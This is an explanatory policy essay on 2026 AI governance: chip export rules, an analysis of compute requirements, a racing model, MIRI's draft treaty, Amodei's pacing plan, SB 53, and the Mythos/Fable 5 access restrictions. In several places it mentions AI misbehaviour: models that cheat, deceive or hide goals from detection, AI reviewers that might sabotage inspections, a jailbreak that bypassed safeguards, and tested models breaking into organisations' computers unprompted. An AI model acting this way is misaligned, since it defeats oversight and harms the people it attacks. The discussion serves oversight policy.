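On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American exports, released a rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect three days later. Chinese companies could not freely import the best chips, but they could rent them in other countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the earlier restrictions mostly covered shipments to China and to companies headquartered there, while companies from restricted countries kept renting capacity elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia. The bureau said existing restrictions should not be "circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

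The rule covers the supply of chips rather than the rental of computing power. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies from restricted countries. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a similar estimate of 750. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* used the same conversion when the Biden administration set limits for whole countries,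 equating 790 million TPP with nearly 50,000 H100s.

The restricted companies are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran and North Korea among these countries, along with Haiti and the Central African Republic, neither of which is expected to train a frontier model. The list comes from arms policy, so it is a rough guide to who might be dangerous with AI.

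BIS wrote much of the rule to prevent evasion. Chips split between two buildings still count together towards the threshold if a network joins them into one pool. Renting to a middleman doesn't avoid the rule either, because it covers a customer from an unrestricted country who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A chip supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. The rule makes suppliers do this work because they can be fined, whereas evaders would ignore it.

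The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that if a data centre later starts serving restricted companies, its owner or operator must get authorisation at that point. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) had told legitimate data centres that the guidance did not require them to stop using their equipment. The new rule gives those already selling large amounts of compute to restricted companies 90 days to obtain a licence.

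The rule makes several exceptions for trusted users. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that recipients with American headquarters are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. Software that only recommends products or videos is largely outside the remote-access control. The rule still burdens some friendly companies. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli chip designers can't qualify as "authorized" under a related part of it and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

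### Why the rule can slow a state but not a small group

A state that wants frontier models needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A single cluster of 750 H100s, running at a fairly typical 40 per cent of its peak speed, would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ FLOP. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that renting chips remotely could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, so losing most of that access would hurt China.

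China would still have the rest of its compute, including Chinese chips, smuggled chips and foreign chips bought legally. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened American policy on legal purchases by moving certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Officials will also review applications for the new remote-access licences case by case, so the effect of the November rule depends a good deal on how often they approve them.

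Enforcement is also slow for a field in which chips are out of date after a few years. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers, has been under investigation for two years on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 but asked Nvidia for records only in May 2025, The Korea Times reports. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. American agents and the Singapore police have since inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

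The rule does almost nothing against a small group. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 126,000, roughly 1 per cent of the threshold. The rule doesn't cover a terrorist cell with no company in a restricted country, even if the cell rents a thousand chips. Lowering the threshold to eight chips still wouldn't catch a cell that lies about who it is. BIS aims the rule at companies renting compute on a large scale, so these gaps aren't a failure by its own standard, but it would be a mistake to count the rule as protection against bioterrorism.

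The November rule also formally repealed a control on model weights. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025, described in Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), had required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government never enforced it. American export policy has thus become stricter about rented chips while dropping its one explicit control on model weights.

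### How denial wears out

Chip controls become less effective at restricting a given AI capability as the compute needed for it falls. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold fall each year. The uncertainty was wide, from five to fourteen months, and halving every five months would mean slightly more than a fivefold fall each year.

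If an ability again takes 10²⁶ FLOP when developers first reach it, and that requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, the requirement after *t* years is 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ. It has fallen a hundredfold, to 10²⁴, when *r*ᵗ = 100, so *t* = log 100 ÷ log *r*. This takes about 4.2 years if the requirement falls threefold a year and 2.6 years if it falls sixfold. The table also shows how long the training would take on a cluster at the threshold of the November rule and on a single server, again at 40 per cent of peak speed.

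| Compute needed (FLOP) | Years until then, threefold fall | Years until then, sixfold fall | Training time on 750 H100s | Training time on 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 0 | 10.6 years | about 1,000 years |
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 years | about 100 years |
| 10²⁴ | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5 to 6 weeks | 10 years |
| 10²³ | 6.3 | 3.9 | 4 days | 1 year |

At first, a company that rents just under the threshold can't realistically train the dangerous model, but four years later it can do so in less time than a licence application might take. The single server is useless for training in most of the table. This makes chip controls look more effective against small groups than they are, because small groups can wait for someone else to do the training.

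The calculation also assumes that outsiders know the methods that make training cheaper. If the leading developers kept all their methods secret, outsiders would have to rediscover them, so their requirement would fall more slowly. That is the reason to protect know-how as well as weights. Such secrecy is hard to maintain because researchers change jobs and developers elsewhere publish their methods.

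Other changes can make the delay shorter than the one shown in the table. A developer can copy much of a hosted model's ability by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. This takes less research and training than the original needed. New techniques can also improve a model after its release. Toner worries that someone might find a way to make public models suddenly much better at hacking. A regulator would then have no new training run to notice.

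Open release shortens the delay most. A cell that would otherwise have waited four years for training to become cheap can use a published model the day it appears. The delay then depends on how soon a capable developer anywhere is willing to publish. That developer doesn't have to wait for cheap training, since some companies that publish weights can afford large clusters.

Measurements of open models suggest delays much shorter than those in the table. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average on its index of general ability. Two months earlier, it had found that a model small enough to run on one high-end gaming chip could match the frontier of six to twelve months before. Saxe's figure for open models is similar, at a few months. But the lag in general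 ability can differ from the lag in a particular dangerous ability, so anyone planning a defence would want to know the lag for the specific ability they fear. A small model may match an older one on exam questions and still be worse at a long hacking operation, or may lack the specialised knowledge needed to make a weapon.

The same lag limits what a national ban could do. According to Singh, Chinese AI companies worry that the US government will restrict or ban Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban might keep those models out of American businesses, but a terrorist could still download them from a server in another country or get a copy made before the ban.

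### Using the delay to build defences

If denial only gains time, its value depends on how people use that time. Toner's adaptation buffer begins when abilities that attackers will soon have appear in the most advanced models, and ends when those abilities are widely available. For hacking, she suggests training the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, using the newest models in defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these examples to sketch the scale of the work required.

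Developers can lengthen a buffer by keeping a new model's weights private for longer. Toner supports such delays but rejects trying to deny access indefinitely. Researchers can lengthen it by giving earlier warning, for example through uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. If trials show that an ability is coming a year before frontier models have it, and open models have it six months after the frontier does, defenders get eighteen months instead of six. Toner thought in 2025 that the warning was already clear for models that help novices make known pathogens, so work on defences should start at once.

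Toner's disagreement with *Superintelligence Strategy* is narrower than it first looks. She reads the paper as calling for prevention with no end date, but the April 2025 version calls nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and says that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Like Toner, the paper supports stockpiles and tougher infrastructure. They still differ on where to put most of the money and political effort, and on how intrusive the controls should become as they lose their effect. The arithmetic above supports Toner's position wherever a defence can be ready in time.

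Biology may be the exception. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers, even if hospitals and power plants are slow to install it, but vaccines need trials, factories and people to give the injections. A Western regulator first approved a Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and most of the world waited longer. An attacker can choose the pathogen and needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to prepare for many pathogens and protect everyone. If attack stays this much easier than defence, people will still be exposed when the buffer ends. This fear underlies Barnett and Scher's doubts about biological defence.

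This objection is strongest against a defence made up of vaccines. Masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection don't depend on knowing which pathogen will come. DNA screening restricts a material the attacker needs, rather than the model, so cheaper compute alone doesn't defeat it. However, some companies don't screen, and some machines let laboratories make DNA themselves. Still, the case for withholding weights is stronger for models with expert skill in making pathogens than for models that find ordinary software flaws. A rule limited to the first group would also restrict far less open AI development.

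Toner concedes that her approach could fail if progress is very fast. Governments might then face several new kinds of attack within a few years, together with economic disruption, international crises and possibly the loss of control over superintelligent AI. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single buffer might be too short, or the defence too hard to build. Denial would also stop working sooner because compute needs would fall faster. Slowing the leading developers could spread the threats over more years, but it would not by itself stop others from copying each new ability soon after it appeared.

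## Controls for a world of well-meaning developers who build misaligned AI

In this world, the leading developers are honest and guard their weights well enough to prevent theft, and their customers don't use the models for harm, such as designing a virus. But one developer has a misaligned model and doesn't notice. Controls that would help have to restrict the companies that a government would otherwise trust most.

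### What a limit on the frontier has to do

Rules against misuse can treat people differently according to how trustworthy they seem. For example, the American chip rule of November 2026 exempts recipients with American headquarters from one of its licence requirements. A similar exemption would defeat a rule against misalignment, because a trustworthy developer's training method can still fail. Such a rule has to cover the developers with the best reputations, and it matters most for them if they are also the first to build AI with dangerous abilities.

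A check at release comes too late for a misaligned model that is already in internal use. Even a check at the end of training may be too late, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher and colleagues say that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as designing its successor.

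A regulator who wants to judge a model before training has no model to test. The regulator could ask for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But the evidence could come only from smaller models and experience with the training method, and some abilities may appear only at full size. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base training limits on what the finished model could do, but they say nobody can confidently predict that. They propose limiting compute instead, because a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check it.

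Someone outside the company also has to make the judgement. A well-meaning developer would presumably correct any error it knew about, so its sincere assurances are weak evidence that it hasn't missed others. Outsiders can start from different assumptions, and they have no product to release. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace.

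But outsiders may not know how to recognise a safe model either. Scher and colleagues at MIRI say that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, an inspector can reject a bad safety case but can't reliably identify a good one. A licensing authority would then have to approve models on weak evidence or refuse nearly all of them. This is a large part of why Scher and colleagues want a ban rather than a licensing system.

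Finally, a limit has to apply to every project near the frontier at about the same time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much further away superintelligence is.

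An agreement that limits frontier developers therefore includes some restrictions on supplying chips to countries outside it, since otherwise those countries would just take the lead. The reason for excluding them, unlike terrorists, is that nobody can see what they are training, even if they are peaceful and their engineers are careful. A country can get access to chips by accepting inspection, but inspection would not make it safe to supply terrorists.

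### How a race makes careful teams less careful

Competition can push developers to hurry even when they fear disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why, using a simple mathematical model in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

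A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care which of them succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting precautions. When µ is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting precautions.

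In an example with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams start with complete safety, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. This is worth 0.01, because winning is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing. The cut also adds a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so each team has an incentive to cut safety.

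As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The teams stop cutting safety at *s* = 0.5, where another small cut would lose them as much as it gains. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team still has only an even chance of winning. More generally, the teams settle at *s* = µ ÷ (*en*), or at complete safety if that number is 1 or more. With five teams, *s* falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent, because a team that expects to win one race in five bears little of the added danger itself and so cuts further.

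Lower enmity helps a great deal. If enmity (*e*) is 0.5, two teams remain completely safe, although five teams still run a 60 per cent risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

They also find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for µ = 2 and *e* = 1, where skill matters more than in the first example.

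| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is behind has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the level of safety the leader keeps depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and keeps its safety, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, at 0.8. The runner-up can then win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.5, and it prefers a nearly 50 per cent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.3, so that the runner-up would have to give up all precautions to win. The leader then wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

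More teams make the race more dangerous when capabilities are either public or completely unknown. If each team knows only its own capabilities, more teams can make the race safer when capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

In the first example, an authority that held both teams to complete safety would remove the risk without changing either team's chance of winning, so both would be better off. The paper doesn't work out what happens if only one team is bound, but its assumptions imply that if one team visibly commits to complete safety, the other does best by setting its safety at about 0.82. The second team then wins two races in three, and the overall risk is about 12 per cent. One company's promise would therefore reduce the risk considerably, but make the less careful company the likely winner.

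Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model is simple. It leaves out uncertain or partial information about capabilities, assumes every team dislikes every other equally, and has the teams go straight to the final result rather than react to one another over time. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, one reader objects that a team may need some kinds of safety to make an AI that works at all, and another suggests adding a government regulator. The model also assumes a single winner, so nobody copies the first AI or builds a second one a few months later.

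The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how safe it is, which is a more serious limitation for the problem of well-meaning developers. A team at *s* = 0.5 knows that it faces even odds of disaster. A real developer may believe that its AI is 99 per cent safe when the true figure is 50. Ending the race would give that developer more time to find its mistake, but no warning that it had made one. The model therefore supports binding all developers at once, but the case for having outsiders judge safety rests on a different argument.

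### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft is the most detailed version of such a regime. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Since nobody knows how much more progress would produce one, the draft also prohibits activities that lead towards it. Its main limits are on the compute used in a single training run.

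| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Ban |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The limits were set at a level where models weren't expected to be dangerous, with room for training to become more efficient. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a better general model by using more compute.

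A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, whatever the developer's nationality. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. During training, the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it found worrying abilities or behaviour. The draft therefore meets the requirement that someone outside the company can stop a training run.

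To enforce a limit on operations, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴, by the paper's calculation. Someone with a cluster just below the size limit could therefore cross the monitoring threshold without permission, but reaching the banned level would be impractical.

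Countries would have 120 days to find and register their larger clusters. Owners could keep their data centres, though some small clusters might have to move to larger sites and be used remotely by their owners. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which looks feasible because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines that print them.

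The existing stock of chips is harder to track. The authors think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The threshold of 16 is thus well below what an agency could detect from outside, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, domestic police and informants.

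The United States and China would lead the regime through an executive council in which each has a veto. Countries that stay out would, by default, be barred from buying AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country or company seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first.

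The veto complicates enforcement between the two leading members. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the whole council's agreement, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Each would still have its own intelligence services, whistleblowers and regular monitoring of declared sites. The draft also lets a member act against a violator without the council's prior approval. But the ultimate deterrent to a cheating superpower would be the threat of sabotage or attack by the other, and relying on that threat is dangerous if the evidence is ambiguous.

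### Why the treaty also restricts research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but think they are unavoidable. Controls on chips alone would become less effective as better methods reduced the compute needed. Progress also sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Such a jump might come with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

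The draft therefore restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. It would ban some of this research and require monitoring of the rest. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities. This line would be hard to draw, since a better way to train a medical model may also work for any other model.

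*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by a co-author of the draft, examines whether anyone could check compliance. It describes 28 possible mechanisms, from whistleblower rewards to stings that catch researchers willing to join a secret project. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants. An AI could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's trade secrets. This depends on the reviewing AI being competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the inspection.

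Small experiments are a serious weakness in the research ban. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have produced about half of them with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Both figures are below the limits at which MIRI's draft treaty starts monitoring. A small group could therefore break the ban using equipment the treaty lets it own privately, and Scher knows of no method that would reliably find all such clusters.

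But the group would also have to make its discovery work at full scale, and many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. Using it for a frontier model would take thousands of chips, and most such chips would be in monitored data centres. Inspectors there could review training code for methods that nobody had published before the ban. So a group that made a discovery in secret might have no large cluster to use it on, unless it also had a secret data centre. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

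The small number of experts would make verification easier. He estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier research, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. He also guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He calls this figure speculative.

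That advantage shrinks as AI takes over the research. Today a secret project needs human experts as well as chips, and those experts may talk about the work, change jobs or object on moral grounds. Once AI systems can do the work, the project needs only the chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher is "uncertain about how easy it will be" to verify research limits, and warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for surveillance or political repression.

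AI research by AI systems also weakens an assumption in the 2025 draft. Scher and colleagues let people keep running existing models partly because, as of August 2025, those models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A year later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Amodei sells such systems, so his account is not independent evidence. But if he is right, a treaty signed now would have to monitor what people do with existing models as well as what they train, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive.

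The authors have other doubts about their proposal. They say that governments do not yet have the political will for it and that all its numbers are guesses. The world would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, and foreign inspectors might learn secrets. Because the chips would still exist, a country that broke the agreement might build a dangerous system before others could stop it. The authors concede that governments could abuse the controls, but argue that a race would concentrate power more, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This comparison works only if someone would manage to align the superintelligence, but the main argument for the treaty is that nobody is on course to do so.

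### A slower pace without a halt

Amodei's essay proposes slowing AI development without halting model training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and would accept outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

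Amodei and MIRI's authors differ sharply on how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

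Scher and colleagues think even five years might be too short, and they plan for a halt that could last decades. They expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They also doubt that AI could do the alignment research quickly, since an AI able to solve the problem may already be too dangerous to trust with it.

The disagreement is largely about how much developers can learn from today's models about later ones. Amodei's case has become stronger in that current models cheat and deceive in ways that researchers can study. But a training method that stops a model from cheating when researchers can catch it may not work on a model that can avoid detection. Extra time is therefore more valuable if companies spend it on methods that could reveal hidden goals than if they spend it correcting each fault they notice.

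Using embedded evaluators is the only one of Amodei's steps that a company can take alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. A team from an outside organisation, such as the evaluation group METR, gets ongoing access similar to an employee's. Its members check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training methods as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that the evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they had started work by November.

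Embedded evaluators address this danger better than a test before release does, because they can see a model during training and internal use. But the role Amodei describes doesn't include the power to stop a training run. If the evaluators found a dangerous flaw and the company disagreed, they could report their findings, but the company would still decide whether to continue. Their independence would also depend on whether the company can end their access after an unwelcome report.

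Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt the idea too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them might give people time to prepare for misuse, but it would do nothing about a misaligned model that the company was already using to write its code.

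Voluntary promises can also change when competition increases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the racing model behaves the same way when everyone's capability is public, because its safety depends on how far ahead it is.

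### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, replaces some of these promises with legal duties. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. These companies must also regularly send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state and report serious safety incidents.

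The law covers the right stage of development, but mainly by requiring disclosure. The company writes its own plan and decides what level of risk is acceptable. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which is little for a company with that much revenue. The law gives no official the power to refuse or stop a training run. The law can still expose a company that ignores its own plan, and it protects employees who report serious dangers.

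The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, applies to the industry more widely but is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. An auditor can look inside a company before it releases a model, but under a voluntary accord the company still decides whether to continue training.

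| Measure | Legal status | Does it reach internal use? | Can an outsider stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Draft | Yes, mainly by limiting what anyone may train | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary commitment | Yes | No |
| SB 53 | State law | Yes, through plans and reports | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Yes, through internal controls and audits | No |

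The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would go further than SB 53 by granting authority for emergency shutdowns. Amodei has also outlined federal legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks acceptable. Thezvi also thinks that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field while setting a good example draws its rivals into a faster race, and that the safety standard it encourages them to meet is still far too low.

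Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are also legally difficult and need government support. For instance, an agreement among rivals to delay their products could violate competition law. Governments have so far shown little interest in a general slowdown. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The United States has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help either country respond after an accident but does not limit what either one trains.

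## Testing both kinds of control on the events of 2026

In 2026, AI companies and the US government kept several of the strongest models from most of the people who wanted them, because they feared hackers would misuse them. That same year, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The restrictions show how well denying outsiders access works in practice, while the break-ins raise the question of whether that would have been enough and whether limits on the developers would have worked better.

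### Vetted access and the order of 2 June

Anthropic warned early in the year that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find software flaws well enough to help hackers threaten critical networks, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). It controlled access to the model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak. Vetted access lets defenders repair their software before attackers have an equally good tool, much as Toner would use an adaptation buffer.

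The security of a partner list depends on the companies connected to it. SOFX's *Unauthorized Group Gained Access to Anthropic’s Exclusive AI Model* (2026) says that by late April, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had reached Mythos Preview through a supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's protection against biological weapons from May 2025 to April 2026. Such openings are not themselves attacks, but checking customers does not stop people who get in through a supplier or contractor.

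On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that invited developers to let the government examine their models early. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. This period comes before even the partners get the model, although news reports often described it as 30 days before public release.

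The length was a compromise. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the resulting gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

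The review is a control on misuse. It measures how much damage someone could do with a model, but not whether the model pursues aims its developer didn't choose. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

### Eighteen days of export controls on Fable 5

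Ten days after signing the order, the government used a compulsory power. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend all access to both versions by foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

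Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nationality is as crude a test of danger as the location of a company's headquarters, which the chip rules use. Taken literally, the directive would have shut out any foreign engineer working on Anthropic's safeguards.

The letter cited national security without giving details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It objected that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws. It argued that recalling every model for such a finding would essentially stop releases of new frontier models across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a clear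 legal process based on technical facts.

The source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models found the same flaws. It also said that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

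Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others can check it by running the same models. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, AsiaOne reported. If he and Anthropic are right, the directive denied foreigners an ability they could get elsewhere. Officials may have had other, secret grounds, in which case outsiders can't judge the decision.

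The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. This order makes some sense for a policy of denial because a small group of known users is easier to watch than the public.

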